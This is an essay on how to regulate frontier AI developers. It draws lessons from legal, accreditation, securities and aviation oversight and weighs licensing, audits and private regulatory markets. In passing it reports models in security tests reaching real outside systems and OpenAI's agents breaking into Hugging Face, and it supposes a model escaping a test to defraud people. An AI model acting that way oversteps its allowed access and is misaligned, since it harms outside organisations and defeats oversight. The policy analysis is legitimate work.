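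Brandeis's laboratory was also supposed to confine the risk to one state. Only a tenth of the licensed firms emphasise Arizona in their marketing, so people elsewhere became part of an experiment that their own states had not approved. The Washington Times (2026) reports that California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have restricted their lawyers' dealings with such firms from other states, while Washington's supreme court has approved a similar pilot scheme. These states acted without good evidence on how the firms' clients fare.

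Arizona responded to the newspaper quickly. By 12 March its judicial council had voted to require licensed firms to provide legal services themselves, not just refer clients to other lawyers, and to devote at least part of their business to people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). Later that year the state's supreme court found that an applicant, DMX Partners, had too little connection with Arizona, though a divided committee had recommended approval (Arizona Supreme Court, *Administrative Order No. 2026-98*, 2026). Having one court in charge made the rules easy to change but did not help the state notice the problem. Chief Justice Ann Timmer told the newspaper that the court lacked the capacity to monitor people all the time.

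### Who approves law schools

American states have also begun to reconsider relying on a single national body. In many states, only graduates of law schools accredited by the American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, can take the bar exam. A council within the ABA accredits the schools and makes its decisions independently.

On 6 January 2026 the Texas Supreme Court took back the power to approve law schools, which it had given to the ABA in 1983. Nine days later Florida's supreme court voted 5–1 to end the ABA's position as sole accreditor there, according to WLRN (2026). Hansen's *Following Texas' Lead, Florida Ends Exclusive ABA Accreditation for Law Schools* reports that the Florida judges decided having the ABA as "sole gatekeeper" was not in the state's interest. Ohio's supreme court has appointed a committee to review accreditation, and Tennessee's has asked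 for public comments, according to Best Law Firms' *Growing ABA Backlash?*.

The case for change is partly about monopoly and partly political. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Supreme Court Takes Over Law School Accreditation From ABA* reports that the Federal Trade Commission supported Texas and called the ABA a monopoly. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the ABA "left of the left" a week before the ruling there. The Trump administration had threatened the ABA's accrediting power because of its diversity requirements. The ABA says it is nonpartisan.

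These changes have not yet produced anything to learn from. Texas's list contains exactly the schools that the ABA accredits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida, Ohio Consider Dropping ABA After Texas Cuts Ties* (2026), or 197 schools by the ABA Journal's count. The states will have something to compare only when one of them makes a different decision about a school than the ABA would.

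California has allowed this kind of comparison for years. According to Texas Standard's *Texas dropped ABA law school accreditation after 4 decades*, graduates of law schools accredited only by the state can become lawyers there. They take the same exam as graduates of ABA-accredited schools, which gives the state a common measure of results that is rare in professional regulation. The measure is imperfect because pass rates depend heavily on which students a school admits, and an exam doesn't show how well somebody will treat clients ten years later.

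A single accreditor also lets graduates use their degrees in different states. If all 50 states set their own standards, a school whose graduates work across the country would have to satisfy every state or limit where its graduates could practise. Texas has promised to keep degrees portable and says it would consider using another multi-state accreditor. Switching to one would replace the ABA but keep the advantages and disadvantages of a single body.

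### One database with 29 owners

Regulators sometimes have to build one system together instead of each trying something different. After American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, regulators took until the end of September to publish a full account. They had to piece together records from separate markets, which was slow and error-prone. In late May 2010, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in shares and options across all American exchanges. The case for pooling this data is that no exchange can detect, from its own records, a manipulator who places one order there and another elsewhere.

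The SEC told the stock exchanges and FINRA to build and run the Consolidated Audit Trail jointly. These are *self-regulatory organisations*, private bodies that make and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the organisations' plan in 2016. They reported the system complete in July 2024. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, puts the process at almost 14 years. By contrast, NASD began collecting data for its own audit trail in 1999, three years after the SEC ordered it to build one, but that system at first covered only shares traded on Nasdaq.

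The CAT also cost far more than planned. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares its 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with an initial 2025 budget of over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from its 29 owners. The SEC (2026) blamed "decentralized governance" for difficulties in administering the CAT. SEC chairman Paul Atkins cited persistent problems with cost overruns, funding and governance. Stock exchanges and brokers would report much the same data, but to the SEC or a contractor it chose. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

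Having 29 owners only partly explains the costs. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system handled 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are roughly equivalent, volume was more than ten times the forecast while the budget was about four and a half times the forecast, so the cost per record was less than half what the plan implied. There were also fewer separate interests than owners. In April the SEC listed 27 owners, 21 of which belonged to four exchange groups. Decisions needed a majority or two-thirds of the votes, so no single exchange could block one.

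Who pays may matter more. Under the current arrangement, the self-regulatory organisations pay a third of the cost, and the brokers for buyers and sellers pay the rest. Brokers have no vote on the committee that runs the system. The organisations can therefore approve $3 million of spending and pay only $1 million of it together, which gives them less reason to economise. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of this arrangement, which brokers had challenged.

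Under the SEC's proposal, Congress would approve the money, which should bring more scrutiny of the budget. But the National Law Review notes that the SEC would recover the money through fees on the self-regulatory organisations, which would probably pass them on to brokers and investors. The SEC also shares responsibility for the old costs, because it decided what the CAT had to collect. It has already helped cut more than $100 million a year from projected costs by relaxing requirements and approving changes while the 29 owners were still in charge.

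The CAT is therefore evidence against making many organisations run a shared system when others pay most of the cost. None of the 29 organisations could build its own version and show that it worked better, so the CAT doesn't count against separate regulators trying different rules.

### Learning about disasters that hardly ever happen

Comparing regulators works best when results come often. Vehicle inspectors produce thousands of results a week, but a regulator whose main job is to prevent a rare disaster may go decades without one, whether its rules are good or bad.

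Suppose two regulators each supervise 50 firms under different rules. Under one set of rules, a firm has a disaster once in 1,000 years on average, and under the other, once in 500. After ten years, the chance that the riskier group has had more disasters is only about 47%. There is a 35% chance that both groups have had the same number, most often zero, and an 18% chance that the safer group has had more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, an overseer would have to wait more than 400 years. Merging the regulators wouldn't solve this, because a single regulator for all 100 firms would see only one or two disasters a decade on average and would have no other set of rules to compare with its own.

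Regulators can instead learn more from each event. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) that organisations can study a single accident in great detail and treat near misses as extra evidence. Aviation does both. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

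Since 1976, pilots from every American airline have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to one national system. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates pilots, but NASA collects the reports, because pilots are more willing to admit mistakes to a body that can't punish them. Near-miss reporting is less useful for preventing a new kind of disaster, which may come without any near misses.

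When disasters are rare and severe, the case for trying several sets of rules at once depends on whom a disaster would hurt. Suppose any set of rules has a 10% chance of containing a fatal gap. If every firm follows the same set, there is a 10% chance that all of them are exposed. If firms are split between two independent sets, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that at least some firms are exposed rises to 19%. Variety is therefore a sensible way to limit the damage when a disaster hurts only the firm's own clients, as when a building collapses, but it adds risk when one firm's disaster could hurt everyone.

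It can be safer to test rules on imagined disasters than on real firms. Bank supervisors do this with stress tests, which estimate each bank's losses in a made-up recession. In July 2010 European supervisors ran a common test, and both of the Irish banks they examined passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A second team with different assumptions might have challenged the results without requiring any bank to follow a second set of rules.

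## How far frontier AI developers resemble a regulated profession

Testing rules against hypothetical disasters, as bank supervisors do, requires people who understand the business well enough to imagine what could go wrong. Few people outside the frontier AI developers understand frontier AI that well. The developers also differ from most professions in their number, whom they could harm and how quickly their work changes, and each difference affects the choice between one regulator and several.

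### A handful of companies

The legal regulators of England and Wales cover about 203,000 people. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes regulating any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold.

The small number of developers is a reason to prefer a single regulator. Suppose six developers could choose among three regulators and began with two each. A regulator that lost one developer would lose about half its fees, a far larger share than Washington Mutual contributed to its supervisor's fees. The government would also learn little from comparing the regulators' results, because any difference might reflect which two developers each one oversaw.

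A single regulator for six companies may hear from hardly anyone else, so Macey's warning about agencies that regulate one industry applies strongly here. Thomas would reduce the developers' financial influence by charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would also work with several regulators.

Medical regulation places most duties on the individual doctor, but in AI the company decides what to train, how much to spend on security and when to release a model. Banks and audit firms are therefore closer precedents than doctors. This difference is not a reason to prefer either one regulator or several, unless a government also licenses AI companies' staff.

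### Harm to outsiders that customers cannot see

Frontier AI meets neither of Ogus's conditions for competing regulators, which are that clients are informed and that outsiders suffer little harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists risks that include cyberattacks by users, unintended harmful actions and theft of the models. Many of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer.

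A customer can see whether a model writes good code but not how well the company protects it from theft. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the relevant facts are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They hope that independent audits would let business customers reward careful developers. But some developers pay little attention to business customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which may not prioritize external sales.

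Insurance could make developers bear more of the harm, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks because these risks are new, potentially catastrophic and hard to price. All this counts heavily against letting developers choose their regulator, but not against having overlapping regulators.

### Rare failures and rapid change

Nobody can compare regulators by how many AI catastrophes they prevent. Smaller failures happen, but they can be hard to find. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in 2026 and found three cases in which its models had reached real outside systems. At that rate, about one in 47,000, an inspector who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

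Such warnings are rare, which is a good reason to collect reports from every developer in one place, as American aviation does with near misses. Several regulators could still use that system.

It is less clear whether rapid change favours one regulator or several. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep altering their models and the software around them. They would review a company's management once or twice a year, check major releases as they happen, and monitor the models' behaviour automatically and continuously. With a single regulator, developers could build one connection for that monitoring instead of a separate one for each inspector. But the regulator's tests could become outdated without anyone noticing, and a second body with different tests might catch the problem. Rapid change therefore favours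 one body for routine monitoring, with some independent scrutiny of its methods.

### Licensing the people who build AI

Some proposals would regulate AI staff more like doctors. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical rules. Professional tribunals would investigate complaints, and an engineer who fell below the minimum standard could lose the right to practise.

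Sharma's example is the rush to build AI tools for hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools, some within four weeks. Studies later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them, and concluded that none was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some.

She expects licensing to strengthen engineers' position with their employers. In an interview with Fordham, she said that engineers who could face a malpractice claim would find it easier to refuse a dangerous instruction, and that a company paying for their malpractice insurance would be less likely to give one. She also hopes a professional body would get engineers to share safety findings that companies now keep secret, as surgeons share new techniques.

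NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) make a narrower proposal in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*. They would license only the people who approve certain AI systems, whom they call AI architects. An architect's professional duties would override the employer's wishes, as an in-house solicitor's do, and the law would protect architects from dismissal for carrying out those duties. Architects would have to carry insurance, as 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must, so that people harmed by their negligence could claim against it. Such insurance might cover the harm from one faulty system for sorting loan applications, but it would hardly cover a disaster affecting millions of people.

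Thomas's version is aimed at frontier developers. Each would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence to sign off required safety tests. Officers from all the developers would sit on a committee that could communicate directly with the board of an industry-funded regulator. The licence would belong to the officer, who could take it to another job.

#### What would the exam test?

Earlier attempts to license software engineers went badly. Texas began licensing them in 1998, but *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) reports that the state allowed broad exemptions and did little to enforce the rules, and that few other states were interested. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, called licensing "premature". The society can expel a member, but *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019)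 notes that without licensing, an expelled member can keep working.

American courts have almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards they apply to doctors and lawyers, according to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) finds little agreement about what duties the builders of AI systems owe the public. For now he prefers strict liability, which would make builders pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. He thinks a malpractice standard may suit some AI work later, once society depends on it.

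Sharma replies that an immature field particularly needs a profession to develop its standards, and that a professional standard can accept several schools of thought. This is a good answer for the hospital tools, whose makers broke rules that other researchers already knew. It is less convincing for the most capable models, because experts still disagree about how to show that one is safe. An exam could test whether candidates know the current methods, but not whether those methods work.

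#### Companies decide, and there are few of them

Licensing also places duties on people who may not control the result. A careful engineer can build one part of a model that the company then releases too early or protects badly. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the way software, hardware and management interact, so checking any one of them alone can mislead. A safety officer with the power to refuse approval has more control than an ordinary engineer, but still depends on what colleagues disclose. NiFhaolain and colleagues say personal responsibility should add to the company's responsibility, not replace it. Otherwise, a company could blame its safety officer for a risk that its directors chose to take.

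A solicitor who falls out with one firm can apply to thousands of others, but a safety officer who blocks a release at one of six developers has only five similar employers left, and they may not want someone with that reputation. A ban on dismissing the officer would help, but the company could still slow the officer's promotion. Many AI experts also own shares in the developers, so a delayed release could cost them money.

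The same dependence could affect a professional body whose members nearly all work for a few companies. Sharma accepts that licensing boards can restrict competition, as North Carolina's dentists did. She suggests keeping current practitioners off the board, or giving half the seats to people from other fields. That would limit the members' power, but the board would still need expert advisers, most of whom would come from the same companies.

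Licensing safety officers looks more practical than licensing every engineer, because it would require agreed standards only for particular tests. If one regulator licensed the officers and supervised their companies, it could compare what the officers and the companies reported. A separate licensing body would overlap with the companies' regulator, but it would give an officer under pressure someone else to turn to.

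### Who can check a developer?

Any regulator of frontier AI developers will need inspectors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist evaluators and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Among non-profit evaluators, METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20.

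Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer is paid about $1 million a year. A regulator with 50 of them would spend $50 million a year on pay alone, and three such regulators would need 150 people from this small field. The shortage of engineers is one of the stronger reasons to have a single regulator, or at least to have several regulators share inspectors.

Larger firms could add to the supply of evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. But the firm's head of AI, Eric Syphard, said many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit matters such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software.

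#### Money, access and friendships

Most evaluators' funding comes from charities and the developers themselves. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. But even an evaluator that refuses their money needs access to their models, and a developer that dislikes the results can withhold access next time.

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15% of their fees. An evaluator whose only clients were six frontier developers could not meet either limit, because at least one would have to supply a sixth or more of its income, or about 17%. It would need other kinds of client or another source of funding. Brundage and colleagues suggested studying payments from insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, and wanted progress by the end of 2026. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors from a central fund,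 but the plants in that experiment also lost the power to choose their auditor.

Personal ties between evaluators and AI developers have caused a public dispute. METR helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics also object to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

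METR's answer about the timing addresses one possible conflict but can't remove every doubt about friendships or future jobs. AI companies and safety officials reasonably reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well qualified to test models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no direct shares in the company. This would use their knowledge without letting them decide the audit's conclusion.

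#### What the assessments leave out

In January 2026, an assessment of an AI model usually offered far less assurance than an audit, although the two sound much alike. The table compares the findings of Brundage and colleagues with practice in older industries.

| | Older industries | Frontier AI assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for listed companies' accounts | Mostly voluntary |
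| Time | Months for aircraft certification | Days or a few weeks |
| Access | Financial auditors see confidential records | Usually the same access as the public |
| Subject | Accounts and the company's internal controls | Mainly the model |
| Terms | Common professional standards | Confidential contracts, negotiated separately |
| Oversight of auditors | PCAOB inspections in the United States | No equivalent body |

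METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in enough depth that Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first frontier AI audits. But they place it at the lowest of four levels of assurance, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says. They estimate that an audit at this level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one based mainly on the auditor's own evidence might cost $1 million or more. They doubt that anyone could yet carry out an audit at the highest level, which would detect a company determined to deceive its auditors.

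The authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would get more work if governments required audits. This gives the authors an interest in finding gaps, but they also know first-hand how little access developers allow. They don't treat older audits as ideal, and cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who miss fraud.

### Four developers and one testing firm

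Having several evaluators helps less if they all depend on the same supplier. During 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached real outside systems in cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. All four companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular, and it said the incidents came from a single problem, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left its test systems connected to the internet while the models were told they were in a simulation. (The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment and had a different cause.)

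Four developers had separate safety teams checking their models, but the teams' tests shared a fault. Three regulators that each hired Irregular would have had the same fault in their tests.

Using one firm also helped once the fault came to light, because Irregular could correct it and warn its other clients. Meta learned of its own incident this way. If each developer had used a different firm, one firm's discovery might not have prompted the others to look.

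The public found out much more slowly. Irregular told the developers in late July, but they announced the incidents separately over seven weeks, and for a time these looked like unrelated failures. In August the firm would not say whether other clients were affected, because its investigation was continuing (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A single regulator for all four developers could have demanded the facts from each and looked for a common cause. If each developer had had its own regulator, the four regulators would have had to share information first.

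Developers can't easily avoid sharing a supplier of security tests. Irregular, with only about 35 employees, is one of the few firms that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular.

SC Media recommends that evaluators record how they set up each test, so they can tell clients months later whether a newly discovered fault affected their results. A regulator could require those records and also ask evaluators which outside suppliers they use. Otherwise, it might ask for two independent assessments and receive two reports based on the same faulty test environment.

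## Competing private verifiers for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose the same firm, Irregular, to run security tests on their models. A government could organize such testing as a *regulatory market*, in which it licenses private regulators, decides what they must achieve, and requires companies to buy oversight from one of them. California now has laws that license or register AI auditors, but they do not require anyone to hire one.

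### How a regulatory market would work

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a market in which private verifiers compete to oversee AI developers, updating an idea they first released in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy oversight under the scheme. They want to fix two failings in how governments regulate AI.

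They call one the technical deficit, meaning that legislatures and agencies can't turn aims such as safety or fairness into technical requirements quickly enough to keep up with AI. Governments have mostly hoped that industry standards bodies would do this, but those bodies have tended to produce procedures instead of tests. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires a business to adopt a policy on responsible AI, set its own objectives and keep records, but lets the business decide what to measure and how much risk to accept.

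The other failing is a democratic deficit. Everyone agrees that steam boilers shouldn't explode, so engineers can write the standard for boilers without much public debate. People disagree about what counts as fair treatment by a program that screens job applicants, and Hadfield and Clark think bodies answerable to voters should settle such questions. Most of the experts on international standards committees work for companies that will use the standards. The public must pay to read the standards. Hadfield and her co-author spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

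In a regulatory market, government would first choose the outcomes it wants. An outcome could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits, would then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.

Every company in the field would have to contract with and pay a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulator would write the detailed rules, check compliance and impose penalties, using powers granted partly by the contract and partly by government. It might also build new tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Government would audit the regulators' results and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short.

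Hadfield and Clark consider a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers had to hire a licensed "red-teaming" company, whose staff attack a model to find out what harm it can do. A group of experts would license these companies. At first the group would apply a broad principle: a company's tests must justify high confidence that terrorists could not use the model to help produce certain toxins. It would review the companies' methods often and add more precise requirements as knowledge improved.

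The scheme could also spare developers from satisfying a different regulator in every country. Suppose seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Some examine the training data, others test the finished product, and one asks panels of people to judge it. Each country would license only the regulators whose methods it trusted. A developer that hired a regulator licensed in three countries could sell in all three, even if their targets differed.

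### Why a few developers make a poor market

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because a regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes would lose its licence. This answers fears of a race to the bottom only if government can tell when a regulator is failing. It often could for self-driving cars, since crashes are frequent enough to count. But it could not judge regulators by counting biological attacks, because waiting for attacks to happen would mean acting far too late.

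In the biological weapons example, the experts would therefore judge the regulators' methods instead of their results. That takes much of the same expertise whose scarcity made government want to delegate the work. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would need more technical staff and enough money to supervise the market properly. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Two of these planes crashed after the American aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work.

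Hadfield and Clark also think that supervising the regulators could be easier than supervising the companies directly. Government might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. But in frontier AI, watching three private regulators instead of six developers would save a government little work. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

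The small number of developers also weakens the threat of losing a licence. Suppose each client brings a private regulator the same future profit, and that failing a developer's model makes the developer leave half the time. If government catches the regulator passing a model that should have failed, the regulator loses its licence and with it the profit from all its clients. With 100 clients, a wrongful pass saves half a client's profit on average but puts 100 clients' profit at risk. Failing the model is therefore more profitable if government catches more than 0.5% of wrongful passes. With two clients, government would have to catch more than 25%.

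More generally, let *q* be the chance that a failed client leaves, *n* the number of equally valuable clients, and *d* the chance that government catches a wrongful pass. If losing its licence is the only penalty, a regulator that cares only about money will be lenient when

*q* > *nd*.

A regulator that also served banks, hospitals and smaller AI companies would have a larger *n*, and so more to lose. Licences in several countries would help in the same way if losing one led to losing the others. So a regulatory market for AI in general is more promising than one for frontier developers alone. But a regulator that earned most of its money from a couple of frontier developers would still have a strong reason to keep them happy.

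Hadfield and Clark list other ways the market might fail. One regulator could take most of the business, or several could collude, so government might have to cap market shares and make it easy for companies to switch regulators. After a serious accident, politicians might dictate detailed rules themselves. Companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with their private regulator, since its decisions might not last.

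### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows much of this design but makes participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met the standards would gain a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection from claims for damage caused by someone else's misuse of its model.

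If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. A developer would also remain liable for its own use of its models, for instance if a model escaped during an internal test and defrauded people.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because phones have so many uses that no company could answer for all of them. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise in AI would otherwise write the first safety standards, one lawsuit at a time. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, since only about half the money awarded reaches them.

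The comparison with telephones supports protection from lawsuits, but not necessarily a voluntary scheme. Ball notes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. The full safe harbour might also leave the hospital without compensation when the person misusing a model is abroad, unknown or penniless.

Liability protection also reduces a developer's incentive to be careful. A firm that bears 20% of the harm from misuse has some reason to prevent it even without a regulator. If certification cuts that share to nearly zero, prevention depends almost entirely on the private body's standards. Ball suggests milder versions, such as limiting protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of damage. Under another, courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Weaker protection might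 lead some developers not to join.

The minimum standard is less clear in Ball's proposal than in a compulsory market. Hadfield and Clark would have government set the outcomes. Ball would have the commission mostly judge whether applicants were technically capable and independent. He would deny it broad power to make rules, so that politicians could not keep adding to its purposes. Lawmakers could set targets later, once they had data on harm. Until then, private bodies would decide what level of safety is enough, so much of the democratic deficit would remain.

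#### One licence, several developers

Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. The rule is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

Suppose a careful developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a failure bad enough to make its private body lose its licence, and two careless developers each have a 5% chance. The careful developer's yearly risk of losing protection is 1% if it is the body's only member, but about 11% if the other two are also members. It therefore has a good reason to look for a stricter body, or at least one with more careful members.

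This works only if the commission is willing to revoke a licence. If one body certified four of the six developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate to do that over one developer's failure. The British government's threat to remove failing anti-money-laundering supervisors was weak for a similar reason. The punishment would also be mild if developers lost protection only for future harm and could join another body within a week.

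### A game between regulators and developers

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how government should pay private regulators. In the model, 50 regulators and 50 AI companies try different strategies and tend to copy those that have earned the most. Government sets the payments but isn't a player.

A regulator moves first. It can invest in good tests, which cost it 1 unit of profit and give it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or it can save the money and catch nobody. The companies see its choice before making their own. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator has invested.

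The companies then race in pairs to bring a new AI product to market. In the main example, cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. A win is worth 100 points at the safe speed and 150 at the unsafe speed, because the money comes sooner. The table gives a company's average score, leaving out some small costs and benefits.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
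|---|---|---|
| **Regulator has not invested** | | |
| Company is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| **Regulator has invested** | | |
| Company is safe | 50 | 40 |
| Company is unsafe | 44 | 25 at most |

With a poor regulator, a company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore cut corners and score 30 each, when they would have scored 50 each if both had been safe. A good regulator slows down any unsafe company it catches, which makes being safe the better choice whatever the rival does. Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for situations like this, in which companies would all be better off if they were all safe but would cut corners if left to themselves.

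#### Two ways to pay a regulator

Bova and colleagues describe two ways for government to pay regulators. Under a "bounty" incentive, government pays them for each unsafe company they catch. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. The next table shows what a regulator earns under each system when the payment is 1.2 units.

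| What the companies do | Bounty: invests | Bounty: doesn't | Vigilant: invests | Vigilant: doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under bounties, the regulator always does better by not investing in good tests. As the last row shows most clearly, once a regulator has good tests, the companies behave safely and it has nobody left to catch, so it earns nothing from the tests it paid for. In the long run no regulators invest, and the companies behave as if there were no regulatory market. Bounties could also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations.

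Under vigilant incentives, a regulator facing the companies in the last row earns 0.2 by investing and nothing otherwise. Bova and colleagues find that, in the dilemma zone, many regulators then invest and unsafe behaviour becomes much less common. It doesn't disappear, because when companies are safe out of habit, as in the first row, a regulator can skip the tests, keep the payment and save the cost. Eventually some companies notice and start behaving unsafely again.

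If government always finds out when a regulator has missed something, the payment *g* only has to be more than the cost of good tests, which is 1 unit in this example. If government finds out only a fraction *a* of the time, a regulator that doesn't invest in good tests keeps the payment the rest of the time. Investing then pays only if *g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *a*), so *g* must be greater than 1/*a*. The payment has to be more than four times the cost of good tests if government discovers one missed problem in four, and more than 20 times the cost if it discovers one in 20.

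#### What the model leaves out

Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government regulator stops unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone completely, but Bova and colleagues still prefer the market because the government would also punish companies when taking the risk would benefit society. In those cases, private regulators tend to stop investing in good tests because the tests no longer earn them anything.

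The case for private regulators depends on how much harm falls on outsiders. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to other people, a regulatory market does more good and excessive regulation matters much less. But avoiding excessive regulation was the market's main advantage over government. A frontier AI disaster could hurt millions of people who never used the technology, so the model gives less reason to prefer private regulators for frontier AI than its headline result suggests.

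The results also depend on numbers that nobody knows. The paper's illustration for language models assumes a 50% chance of disaster and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping precautions. With those figures, an unsafe company's expected gains are twice those of a safe one, so regulation is mostly harmful in the model. The same equations could give the opposite result if the gain in speed were smaller or if harm to outsiders were counted.

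The model's most important omission is that companies are matched with a regulator and can't choose one. It shows how to keep regulators alert but doesn't test whether companies would look for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably, and they don't model capture. They suggest that a company would find it harder to collude with many regulators than with one. That is true if the company has to satisfy all of them, but a company that can choose its regulator needs to win over only one.

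### California's registered auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Neither requires developers to have an audit. Both build on SB 53, an earlier law that requires certain frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Under AB 1405, according to Mondaq, nobody in California may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors mainly have to provide information, such as their qualifications, services and procedures, so registration is weak evidence of how good they are.

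The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't assess its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. It must describe the limits of its work in its report and keep its records for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the state's attorney general.

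These rules would deal with an auditor who owned shares in a developer or had just left its safety team, but they leave the developer free to choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. They may also limit an auditor's dependence on a single client, depending on how the agency interprets "other interest". The agency could reasonably decide that an auditor earning half its income from one developer isn't objective. That would be difficult for specialist evaluators because there are so few developers.

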